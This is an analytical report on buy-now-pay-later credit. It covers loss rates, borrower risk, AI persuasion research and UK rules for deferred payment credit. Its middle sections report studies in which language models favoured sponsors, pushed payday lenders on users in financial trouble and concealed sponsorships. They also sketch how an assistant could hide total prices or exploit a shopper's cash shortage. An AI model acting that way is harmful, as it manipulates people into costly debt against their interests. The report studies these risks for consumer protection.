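A Klarna spokesperson called BNPL "a fairer, lower-risk alternative to high-cost credit" in American Banker's *BNPL growing as charge-offs and late fees decline*. Much of the case for that claim rests on low default rates. Between 2019 and 2022, US borrowers defaulted on 2% of their BNPL loans but on 10% of their credit cards, according to the CFPB's January report. These were the same people, so safer customers can't explain the gap.

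The comparison is still biased in favor of BNPL, because it counts a card with hundreds of purchases as one account and every BNPL purchase as a separate loan. The size and even the direction of the gap depend on what one divides the losses by.

| Measure | Pay-in-four | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loans or card accounts in default, 2019–2022 | 2% | 10% |
| Losses as a share of money spent, 2022 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
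| Losses as a share of money spent, 2023 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Losses as a share of the balance owed, 2023 | about 16% | about 4% |

The figures for losses as a share of money spent come from the Congressional Research Service, which considers spending the cleanest basis for comparison. The 16% is a rough estimate of losses as a share of the balance owed. Six lenders made $43.9 billion of loans in 2023, which implies that borrowers owed about $2.5 billion at any moment, and the lenders lost about $0.4 billion. This measure makes pay-in-four look worse than it should, because a lender can lend the same dollar almost nine times a year and each loan can go bad. Measured against spending, BNPL is about as risky for the lender as a credit card.

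Even a very low loss rate would not show that borrowers are doing well. Lenders usually require automatic repayment from a bank account or card, so they often get their money before the borrower has decided what to pay first. Dana, who repaid every instalment on her phone by cutting her food budget, would count as a success in every row of the table. The CFPB warned in its June study that automatic payments could leave people short of money for their other debts, as Payments Dive reports. Low losses do show that few loans end with the borrower unable or refusing to pay, which rules out the worst fears about pay-in-four.

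Borrowers benefit from not paying interest. Nearly 96% of loans from the four fee-charging lenders incurred no late fee in 2023, and most of those borrowers will have paid only the sticker price. But interest-free lenders may charge in other ways. The lender Zip charges an instalment fee that can amount to over 31% a year, according to the National Consumer Law Center, and some lenders sell subscriptions or charge for one-time cards that work at other shops.

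BNPL is also cheaper than carrying a balance on a credit card, where Wang puts typical interest at 18% to 30%. But if the buyer of the $240 coat had used a card at 24% and repaid it on the same six-week schedule, the interest would have been about $3.30. One $8 late fee is more than the saving on two such purchases. A buyer who would have carried the full balance on the card for a year saves nearly $58. For that buyer, the fixed schedule may be worth more than the absence of interest, because it forces them to pay off the debt.

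All of this assumes that BNPL replaces card debt. A shopper who would otherwise have bought nothing saves no interest by using BNPL. In the UK data, Chan and colleagues found that extra BNPL came on top of people's other borrowing, at least in the short run. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFPB's June study found some substitution in the US, but only between BNPL and closely similar products.

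Supporters also say that BNPL helps people with thin credit files, meaning too little borrowing history for a lender to judge. In 2022 the six US lenders did approve 62% of applicants who had no score from FICO, the main US credit scoring company, not counting those offered a smaller loan or asked for a larger deposit. But these people took only about 4% of loans. Most BNPL users already have other debts, particularly on credit cards, according to JPMorganChase.

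Repaying pay-in-four loans also doesn't usually help people with little credit history build one. As of February 2026, Affirm was the only major US lender that reported all its pay-in-four loans to a credit bureau. Someone could repay fifty loans from another lender on time without looking any more creditworthy to a bank.

### Who fares worst

Defaults are concentrated among people with the weakest credit records. The CFPB found that borrowers with "deep subprime" scores, below 580 on FICO's scale of 300 to 850, took 45% of US pay-in-four loans in 2021 and 2022 and defaulted on 3.5% of them. Borrowers with no score defaulted on 4.1%, and those with scores of 620 or more on less than 1%. People aged 18 to 24 defaulted on 2.9% of their loans, about twice the rate of people aged 41 to 64.

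In the UK, the FCA's 2022 Financial Lives survey found that adults with characteristics of vulnerability were more likely to use deferred payment credit and to use it often. These characteristics include poor health and having little to fall back on if something goes wrong.

Heavy users are the greatest worry. In 2022 the typical US borrower took four loans, but the typical heavy user took 23. If those purchases were of average size, they came to about $270 a month. They would also have led to 69 automatic repayments, more than one a week, on dates that depended on when the person shopped. About two thirds of heavy users' loans went to people with subprime credit scores or no score.

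Loan stacking, or holding several BNPL loans at once, is common well beyond this group. About 63% of US BNPL borrowers did it at some point in 2022, and 33% had loans with different lenders at the same time. Stacking isn't necessarily a bad sign, since three loans for small purchases may add up to no more than an ordinary card bill. But a card company sees the whole bill, while each BNPL lender generally sees only the loans it made. Three lenders could therefore each approve a sensible-looking loan to someone who can afford only one.

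The 33% figure is probably too low because one lender, responsible for about 19% of transactions, supplied too little information for the CFPB to match its loans to credit records. The agency's 2023 figures are totals for each lender, so they can't show how many people borrowed from several. There is therefore no comparable count of stacking in the US since 2022, although pay-in-four lending has roughly doubled since then. The Congressional Research Service adds that nobody knows how common stacking is among the longer instalment loans, which are larger and often charge interest.

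Missing records also limit what researchers can learn about harm. A bank that can't see someone's BNPL debts may lend them more than they can manage, and if they default, it would appear in the data as a failed bank loan. The January report contains no data on late payments, so a heavy user who paid every loan two weeks late would look the same as one who always paid on time.

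## Can machines talk people into borrowing?

Machines can probably talk people into borrowing, at least for small loans, but nobody has shown it directly. Language models are very good at steering people from one product to another. Most will also favour a sponsor when the company running them asks, even if the sponsor is a payday lender. But none of the experiments described here had a language model try to sell a real loan to a real borrower, so the answer depends heavily on how far results from books and investment funds apply to credit.

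### What an agent can do that a checkout page can't

Suppose a man asks a shop's AI assistant about a £240 bicycle for his daughter. He could pay in three instalments of £80, and he mentions that he had to replace the clutch in his car last week.

The assistant can talk about the £80 instalment throughout and leave the £240 total to the confirmation screen. Instalment prices already make people spend more, and a conversation offers many chances to repeat the smaller number. The assistant can also wait to offer credit until the man has picked a colour and asked about delivery, when he half thinks of the bicycle as bought. A checkout page shows everyone the pay-later button at the same point.

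The clutch also marks him as short of cash this month, so he may well accept credit. Researchers who built an advertising chatbot point out in Fast Company Middle East that even a single conversation can reveal a lot about a person. People may also reveal more to a machine that sounds human, as Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) found in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* among truck drivers who took calls from a voice bot that used interjections and filler words.

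The assistant can also answer the shopper's objections. If he says that £240 is a lot this month, it can reply that he needs to pay only £80 today. If he says he dislikes owing money, it can tell him that the plan charges no interest. Both answers may be true. But the assistant learns from each objection what is holding him back, and because another reply costs the shop almost nothing, it can keep answering long after a human salesperson would have given up.

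The assistant's questions can also steer a shopper. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated test of shopping agents, argues for studying what an agent asks as well as what it answers. Asking "Red or blue?" moves the sale along, while asking "Will you have £80 to spare in January and again in February?" might end it.

### Pressure that nobody wrote

A model can learn these tactics without the company writing them into its software. Online shops already measure their conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, and they could train a model on that number. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's replies and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Suppose a reply scores 1 when the shopper takes the payment plan and 0 when they don't. If 10 in 100 shoppers accept after replies that mention only the instalment, and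 8 in 100 accept after replies that also give the full price, training will gradually remove the full price without any employee deciding to hide it, and perhaps without any noticing.

That score also leaves out what happens to the shopper afterwards. The shop records the sale within minutes, but a missed payment comes weeks later and a smaller grocery budget is never recorded. A company could add late payments and complaints to the score if it chose to.

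Prompting can have a similar effect without any training. Companies usually steer a model with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed five leading models to persuade people to choose sponsored books, then looked at which tactics the models chose on their own. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They were also more likely to tailor the pitch to the reader (65 points) and to mention the book's popularity (33 points). They rarely made things up (3 points).

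The models also talked down the unsponsored books, either by attaching caveats and warnings or by giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. These two habits predicted a sale better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models adapted to each conversation and some readers may have been easier to persuade. An assistant offering a payment plan could treat the alternatives, which are paying in full, buying something cheaper or waiting, in the same way. For example, it might describe the plan in four warm sentences and mention waiting only briefly at the end.

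Training a model to persuade may well produce more pressure than prompting it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which extra training and strategic prompts made models more persuasive on policy issues, though that evidence comes from politics. Wu and colleagues' own tests of commercial bias used only prompts, so a model that a retailer had trained on its sales figures could behave worse than any they tested.

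### Do models favour whoever pays?

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In the basic test, a model played the assistant on a flight-booking site and had to recommend one of two flights. One was almost twice as expensive, but its airline paid the site a commission. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour that airline.

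Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

In another of their tests, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could have followed that instruction fully without ever mentioning the lenders. Nine of the ten models recommended them in more than 60% of trials, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so in every trial where they used little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did (0% to 1%), so a sponsorship prompt doesn't make this behaviour inevitable.

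Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which Wu and colleagues had not used. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. These rates may be too high, because the software counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". It would have counted "avoid payday loans" as a promotion. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated that this kind of error occurred less than 2% of the time, but finding no errors in 30 replies is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. Even at that error rate, the models would have promoted the lenders in well over four fifths of trials.

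Wu and colleagues also tested the models with a user who couldn't afford either flight. The models still recommended the sponsored flight 31.5% of the time on average, although buying it would have pushed the user further into debt. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning switched on, recommended it in 93% of trials for users whose profiles suggested a low income.

In the basic test, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often to users who seemed badly off (49%) than to those who seemed well off (64%). Maier and colleagues found a much larger gap when they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo exact figures. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the sponsored rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by 7 points at most. Models might not show this restraint with poorer users when credit is on offer, because credit makes a £240 purchase look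 like an £80 one. Neither team tested this.

Models also often hid the sponsorship. In one test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that paid no commission. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the settings. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it at least 95% of the time, despite its caution about payday loans. Models hid prices much less often, and Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights.

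The concealment figures come from another AI model acting as judge, and they depend heavily on which judge is used. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, one classified 5% as concealing a sponsorship, and the other two classified about a third that way.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less, though often only partly so, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it even more, often in over 90% of trials. Maier and colleagues had the user ask first for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, which cut sponsored recommendations across the ten newer models from 46.9% to 1.0%. This simple fix works well for flights, but a table of loans would need a row for not borrowing at all, and Maier and colleagues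 doubt that someone in financial distress is in a position to shop around.

All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better, though that isn't guaranteed. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in GPT, but worse in Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

*Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that when people asked about small-business banking, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended the fintech company Mercury far more often than licensed financial institutions. A skew like this doesn't prove that anyone paid for the recommendations.

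### What happens when people know the seller is a machine

The best-known field experiment on selling by machine predates ChatGPT by several years. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a bot or a person. The customers came from a financial services company, according to RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans*. The product was probably a loan renewal. Coursework from IIT Gandhinagar, apparently based on the same data, describes short scripted calls with a 24-hour renewal offer and lists each customer's loan amount and recent loan inquiries.

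There were six groups. Proficient salespeople called one and inexperienced staff called another. The bot called the other four. It told one group that it was a bot at the start, one after the conversation, one after the purchase, and one not at all.

The bot sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff when customers weren't told it was a bot. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence hadn't changed.

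Disclosing the bot later hurt sales less, so Luo and colleagues recommend it to companies. But a disclosure that comes after the decision is nearly useless to the customer.

This result is now mostly of historical interest. The bot followed a tight script and couldn't have handled the man with the clutch. The customers also hadn't asked for a call and probably expected a person. Even in 2019, the effect was weaker among people who had used AI before.

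Later work found a smaller effect. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a truck-sharing platform's voice bot called 11,000 drivers about jobs. Disclosing the bot at the start of the call cut the chance of a response by about 11%. Adding filler words and interjections to its speech raised that chance, even when the bot was disclosed. The 11% and the 79.7% aren't directly comparable, because a driver who answers a call about work isn't buying anything. But the experiment suggests that a designer can recover much of the response lost to disclosure.

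Shoppers today usually open an AI assistant on purpose and know what it is, so a notice that they are talking to an AI gives them no new information. LendingTree's *49% of AI Chatbot Users Say AI Has Influenced a Financial Decision*, based on a July 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, found that 89% of chatbot users considered chatbots at least moderately accurate. When asked where they would first look for a good deal on a new financial product, 16% of chatbot users chose a chatbot, 13% their bank and 9% a financial adviser.

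### How often people follow a persuasive chatbot

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US and let each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so random choices would be sponsored about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot. The researchers then asked whether the system had pushed any books and, if so, which ones. The last column below gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, counting anyone who had noticed nothing as zero.

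| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that put sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

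The chat format by itself made little difference, but instructing the models to persuade more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, so a model that won't push payday loans can still be effective at promoting books.

The warning and labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. This is a problem for any rule that relies on disclosure, because a label shows that a company paid for a product's placement but not which caveats the assistant attached to the other products.

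The readers could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book as often as everyone else. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and about two thirds of the readers gave theirs up for a dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which book they got. The chatbot changed which book readers chose but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, didn't make them more likely to turn down the dollar to keep it.

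*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer to credit. Participants put small sums into one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. Someone paying in 100 units at a time kept 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units' worth of investment in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second, so the second was better whatever the market did. For small enough payments, the first fund was better. In every case one choice was a mistake, which makes it possible to measure harm as well as influence.

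Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better of two funds. Others first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the funds but had given no sales tactics. The share who chose the better fund was 87% when the chatbot promoted it and 34% when it promoted the worse one.

The chatbot also swayed people who understood the task. Among participants who invested larger amounts, 88% chose the better fund on their own, but only about 48% did so after the chatbot had promoted the worse one.

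In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told participants that the bank's bonus depended on which fund they chose, but not which fund would earn it. The researchers expected this to make people more sceptical, but it made almost no difference. After good advice, 90% chose correctly, compared with 35% after bad advice.

The stakes were tiny, however. By the experiment's figures, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested the maximum about 6p on average. A person might reasonably trust the chatbot rather than do the arithmetic for 6p, but still check the figures on a £5,000 loan.

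The chatbot also did better than human participants who earned a commission for promoting a fund. These participants got 80% of people to choose correctly when they promoted the better fund and 49% when they promoted the worse one. Professional financial advisers managed 82% and 38%, close to the chatbot's results, and there were too few advisers to say with confidence that the chatbot beat them.

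It is less clear why the chatbot did so well. Most participants sent only one message, whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the chatbot didn't wear them down. The arguments it used don't explain the gap either. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings accounted for most of the difference. But the same model had given the advice, so it may have given higher ratings to its own style.

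Other comparisons with people have had mixed results. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that models can be more persuasive than people who have a financial incentive to persuade. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find models at least as persuasive as people and others find them less so, with context explaining much of the variation. For a company that sells credit, a model that matches an average salesperson and can talk to every customer at once would be enough.

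### Machines that collect debts

The experiments with real borrowers are mostly about collecting debt. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Handing the case to a person six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but never all of it. A year later, borrowers first called by the AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025). They were also more likely to miss later payments.

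*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports nearly the opposite from two field experiments with a loan collection firm. Its AI agents, which didn't reveal that they were AI, outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94% when they showed an emotion that suited the situation. When the emotion didn't suit it, they didn't always do better than humans. The two sets of callers may have differed in quality, or disclosure may have mattered here too.

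Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise made to a machine. Even if this makes AI poor at getting people to repay debts, it could still be good at persuading them to borrow. A debt collector needs the borrower to give up money and keep a promise for days or weeks. A seller of credit gives the customer something now and needs only a click, after which the lender collects the payments automatically.

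PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) reports that lenders have begun using AI to arrange payments with struggling borrowers and help them choose hardship programmes, with staff reviewing cases where the borrower still cannot afford the new terms.

### From books and funds to loans

Very little of this evidence concerns a real decision to borrow. Luo and colleagues come closest, if their customers were renewing loans, but their bot was an older kind of caller that followed a script. The people in the collection experiments had already borrowed. Participants chose investments in Greubel and colleagues' study and books in Salvi and colleagues' study, and the payday loan tests involved no human borrowers.

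The results should carry over best to the choice between payment methods. A shopper who has decided to buy and is choosing between a debit card and a BNPL plan is in much the same position as a reader choosing between two books. Both options look fine, and little seems to be at stake today. If a chatbot can more than double the share of people who choose a sponsored book, it can probably move many shoppers from their card to a plan.

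It is harder to say whether a chatbot could get people to buy something on credit that they wouldn't otherwise buy. The $1 test is evidence against this, since persuasion didn't make readers value their books more. But BNPL raises spending even when nobody argues for it, so the chatbot might only have to get people to accept the plan, and the smaller payment today would then lead them to spend more.

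The evidence is harder to extend to large loans. Salvi and colleagues list financial products among the things they haven't tested, and someone borrowing £10,000 has a strong reason to compare rates and usually has more time to do it. But someone desperate for money may not compare anything, and most models recommended a payday lender to just such a user.

### Talking people out of debt

The same abilities can also help borrowers. When Greubel and colleagues' chatbot promoted the better fund, it helped the weakest participants most. Among those who invested smaller amounts, 28% chose correctly on their own, and 74% to 86% did so after the chatbot's advice. A chatbot that argued equally well against an expensive loan could save people a lot of money.

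General-purpose models without a sponsor seem to lean against borrowing. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), which combines a survey with simulations, finds that about half of respondents use language models for financial advice and that the advice broadly agrees with standard economic theory. The advice also implies an unusually strong preference for having money later over spending it now. An adviser with that preference would rarely recommend borrowing for a treat. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that AI encourages people to spend less and save more for retirement.

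Models can also resist pressure to give bad financial advice. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) describes tests in which investors pressed seven models to approve fraudulent schemes. The models kept up their warnings and switched to endorsing a scheme only 0.27% of the time. That pressure came from the user, whereas in the payday loan tests the push towards payday lenders came from the company's system prompt. Models seem to resist customers who want a warning withdrawn much better than they resist the business that deploys them.

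Older software has helped people who already owe money. The FCA's *Occasional Paper 61* describes a randomised UK trial of automated advice on repaying loans. Repayment suits automated advice because the best choice doesn't depend on a person's appetite for risk or view of the markets. People made better decisions while they had the advice, but they barely learned from it. *Improving Household Debt Management with RoboAdvice*, on the same trial, reports that people who made every choice unaided learned the most. Someone who relies on an assistant to manage their debts may therefore be no better prepared when a different assistant offers them a new loan.

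Some people also get worse advice than others. Blumberg reports that prompts written by women, or by people with lower financial literacy, led to recommendations that would leave them with less wealth. Models may also give advice without asking for necessary facts such as income, which helps determine whether a loan is affordable. In LendingTree's test of 20 money questions, ChatGPT's answers were generally accurate, but it told a 50-year-old couple with $100,000 in savings to put away more than $30,000 a year without asking what they earned.

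## What does UK law require of an AI agent that offers credit?

A lender that uses an AI agent to offer credit to UK borrowers must explain the loan, check that the borrower can afford it, and avoid exploiting the borrower's weaknesses. A shop or AI platform has far fewer legal duties. It can introduce people to interest-free buy-now-pay-later credit without a licence, but it must still follow the rules on credit advertising and unfair selling.

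### The regime that began in July 2026

Until 15 July 2026, a company could offer deferred payment credit (DPC) in the UK without authorisation. The Treasury ended that with *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities etc.) (Amendment) Order* (2025), and the FCA set out the detailed rules in policy statement PS26/1, *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026). About a fifth of UK consumers, or 10.9 million adults, used DPC in the year to May 2024.

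The regime covers interest-free loans where the lender and the shop are different companies. It does not cover shops that let customers pay them directly in instalments. The order also stops lenders from avoiding the rules by buying goods from the shop and reselling them to the customer on instalments, which would make the lender and the seller the same company. The regime excludes credit for insurance premiums, some loans arranged through employers, and some credit for tenants of social landlords. Loans taken out before 15 July also remain unregulated, even if borrowers are still repaying them.

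Making new DPC loans without permission is now a criminal offence. Lenders that already had permission for consumer credit could carry on. Others could register for temporary permission if they were offering DPC on 15 July 2025, though the FCA expected only a few firms to need it. Firms with temporary permission must follow nearly all the same conduct rules as fully authorised firms, and they will lose that permission if they don't apply for full authorisation by mid-January 2027.

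### What the borrower has to be told

Before the borrower agrees, the lender must give them what the FCA calls key product information. For the woman buying £120 boots in three payments of £40, that means:

- the price of the boots (£120) and the amount of credit (£80, if the £40 she pays today is a deposit)
- the interest rate (0%)
- the number, size and frequency of the payments, with dates if the lender knows them
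- the £6 fee for a missed payment and the possible damage to her credit record
- whether the lender will, or may, check her file at a credit reference agency
- where to find her rights and the full terms.

Other details, such as how to withdraw from the loan or complain about it, need only be available to her. A link is enough if she can reasonably be expected to find and open it.

The FCA does not prescribe a format. Some consumer groups wanted lenders to be required to explain that deferred payment credit (DPC) is a form of credit, and others wanted extra steps to slow the purchase down. The final rules require neither. Lenders have to state the "amount of credit", but they do not have to say explicitly that the customer is taking out a loan.

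The accompanying guidance is more useful against a persuasive chatbot because it covers everything else the lender gives the customer at the same time as the key information. None of that material should disguise, diminish or obscure the key information. A lender whose chatbot wrote "it's only £40!" above an accurate repayment schedule would struggle to meet that standard. A separate rule forbids lenders from unfairly encouraging customers to sign up quickly without time to consider the information. That would cover "your size won't be around for long" if the lender's own chatbot wrote it.

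Agreements made orally at a distance are an exception. The lender can read out the key information beforehand and send everything in writing immediately afterwards. The exception suits telephone sales, but it also seems to cover loans agreed through a voice assistant. The borrower would then agree to a list of figures and conditions after only hearing them.

### Checking that the borrower can afford it

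Lenders must now assess creditworthiness before every DPC loan, including loans under £50. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the case. The lender can skip estimating the customer's income and spending if there is obviously no material risk that the loan is unaffordable, but it must be able to show why that was obvious.

The warning signs in PS26/1 include recent bad credit history, earlier missed payments (even if the customer later caught up), and several current loans from the same lender whose repayments add up. A strong repayment record is a reassuring sign, provided the lender's earlier assessment was recent and thorough enough.

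Dana, who cut her food budget to pay for a phone, shows the weakness of relying on past repayments. A lender that checked her income and spending would see that she had about £50 a month left after food to meet a payment of £120, but her repayment record would show no missed payments. If a lender had done a reasonable assessment some months earlier, when her rent was lower, it might lend to her again without looking at her budget.

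The FCA's cost estimates suggest that lenders will often rely on their own records. The FCA expects 856 million enquiries to credit reference agencies over ten years, at 22p each, compared with 2.6 billion DPC transactions, or about one enquiry for every three loans. A lender doesn't need to pay for a new report each time a regular customer borrows, but without one it can't see what that customer has borrowed elsewhere since the last check. The FCA's rules also don't require lenders to report DPC loans to the agencies, although many report to some of them. Lenders could therefore miss some loan stacking.

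A chatbot may give the lender better information than a credit file does. PS26/1 lets lenders use "other factors and information sources available to the firm", which presumably include a conversation with the lender's own chatbot. If a customer has just typed "I'm broke until Friday", the lender can hardly claim it was obvious there was no risk. It would need to make sure that what the customer tells the chatbot reaches the software that decides on the loan.

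### Missed payments and complaints

When a borrower misses a payment, the lender must notify them as soon as possible and tell them what they owe and the likely consequences. It must give reasonable notice before ending the agreement or demanding early repayment, and at that stage it must tell a borrower in arrears about free debt advice. The FCA has not capped late fees, but it expects them to be no higher than necessary to cover reasonable costs. A borrower can ask a court for a "time order", which allows more time to pay. One trade association told the FCA there was no evidence that people with regulated credit use time orders.

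The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, can consider complaints about DPC loans that borrowers took out on or after 15 July 2026 from UK-based lenders. The lender may have to pay a fee of up to £650 per case, nearly ten times the average DPC loan of £67. Several lenders objected that settling a complaint with no merit would be cheaper than fighting it. The FCA and the ombudsman accept that the fee may be out of proportion, but they don't expect a large number of claims, because so little money is at stake in each one.

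The ombudsman's new powers cover lending. Someone who believes a shop's AI assistant persuaded them to take out a loan would probably have to complain about what the lender did, such as a poor affordability check, because the shop needs no authorisation to introduce customers to the lender.

### The first five months

Little is known about how well the regime is working. Most of the coverage is from launch day, when *A £3bn reckoning that will reshape buy now, pay later* (Norman, 2026) described Klarna and Zilch coming under the FCA's supervision, and *7 things you need to know about new 'buy now, pay later' rules* (Witherden) told readers of the consumer group Which? to expect stronger protections.

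The FCA's reporting rules will delay better evidence. Larger authorised lenders normally send the FCA data on every loan, but it has exempted DPC loans made before April 2027. Lenders with temporary permission start reporting later still, and they don't have to report complaints until they are fully authorised. The FCA can ask any lender for data sooner if it suspects a problem. It also plans to ask about access to DPC in its Financial Lives survey from 2026.

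### The Consumer Duty and a chatbot's words

The Consumer Duty, the FCA's general standard for how financial firms treat ordinary customers, requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes. This includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers understand what they are buying. The Duty applies whether the firm communicates through an employee, a web page or a language model.

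The FCA's guidance on good faith comes close to describing the manipulative reply about the boots. It gives two examples of bad faith: exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to mislead them, and taking advantage of their vulnerability in a way likely to cause them detriment. A lender whose chatbot wrote "After the week you've had, you deserve something nice" would find it hard to defend the message.

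Harm is also easier to foresee than it was a few years ago. Wu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested would recommend payday lenders to a user in financial trouble when the system prompt encouraged it. A lender that tells a model to promote payment plans, or trains it to increase the share of shoppers who accept them, can't plausibly claim to be surprised when the model pushes the plans on people who can't afford them.

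The Duty does allow persuasion. A lender's chatbot can recommend a plan, as in the honest second reply about the boots, and the FCA accepts that customers remain responsible for their own choices. Cases between these two replies are harder. A chatbot might give every required fact but, like the models selling books, describe the alternatives with little enthusiasm. Whether that exploits a bias or is ordinary salesmanship is a matter of judgement. A debt advice charity asked the FCA for clearer expectations about behavioural bias and vulnerability, but the FCA considered its existing guidance sufficient.

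Firms must also test their communications where appropriate and monitor how customers respond to them. Testing a web page is straightforward because every customer sees the same one. A language model writes something new each time, so a lender can only test a sample. Suppose a chatbot gives a manipulative reply in one conversation in 1,000. A lender that reads 200 test conversations has an 82% chance of finding no manipulative replies. It would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the chatbot talks to a million customers, about 1,000 of them will get a manipulative reply.

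Monitoring outcomes may therefore work better than testing the chatbot's wording. A lender could compare the rates of late payment, withdrawal and complaint among customers who borrowed after talking to the chatbot with those among similar customers who used an ordinary checkout. Higher rates among the chatbot's customers would reveal a problem even if no single reply looked bad. The comparison would still miss people like Dana, who pay on time by eating less, so the lender would also have to ask customers how they are affording their repayments.

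Vulnerable customers may tell a chatbot that they have just lost their job. Under the Duty, a firm dealing one-to-one with a customer should tailor its communications where appropriate and check that the customer has understood them. A good chatbot could do this better than most call centres by slowing down, giving the total first and suggesting that the customer wait, but a badly designed one could use the same information to sell them credit.

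These requirements apply only to firms that the FCA regulates. A shop or AI platform without FCA authorisation has no Consumer Duty to its users, however much its assistant influences them.

### Who can introduce a borrower to a lender

A business needs FCA authorisation, in most cases, to carry on credit broking, which includes introducing a prospective borrower to a lender, presenting or offering the borrower a credit agreement, and helping them apply. Only explaining how loans work isn't credit broking, but a company whose AI assistant sends users to a particular lender's application page is probably acting as a broker.

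DPC is an exception, because the Treasury's order excludes from credit broking all "activities carried on in relation to a regulated deferred payment credit agreement". The wording doesn't specify who carries on the activities, though officials usually describe the exclusion as an exemption for merchants, since its purpose was to let shops show a pay-later button without a licence. The FCA's guidance on the boundaries of regulation repeats the exclusion without limiting it to merchants, and its summary of the rules lists DPC broking among the activities that stay unregulated.

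An AI platform that is neither the shop nor the lender can therefore use the exemption. It could recommend a lender's interest-free plan to a UK shopper, and apparently earn a commission on each loan, without authorisation as a credit broker. This is the natural reading of the order, though its drafters probably did not have it in mind.

The Treasury originally kept only one group of DPC brokers within the rules, businesses that sell in people's homes. According to HM Treasury's *Domestic premises suppliers and Buy-Now, Pay-Later (BNPL)* (2025), these businesses used to offer credit mainly for large sums repaid over several years, which sometimes led to pressure-selling. The BNPL industry raised the issue with the Treasury in March 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities etc.) (Amendment)* (2025) reports that a second order then exempted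 these sellers too, from 3 December 2025. This may have been reasonable for a plumber offering to split a £300 bill. But the Treasury had wanted to license only the brokers who talk to customers in their own homes, and an assistant on a phone also does this.

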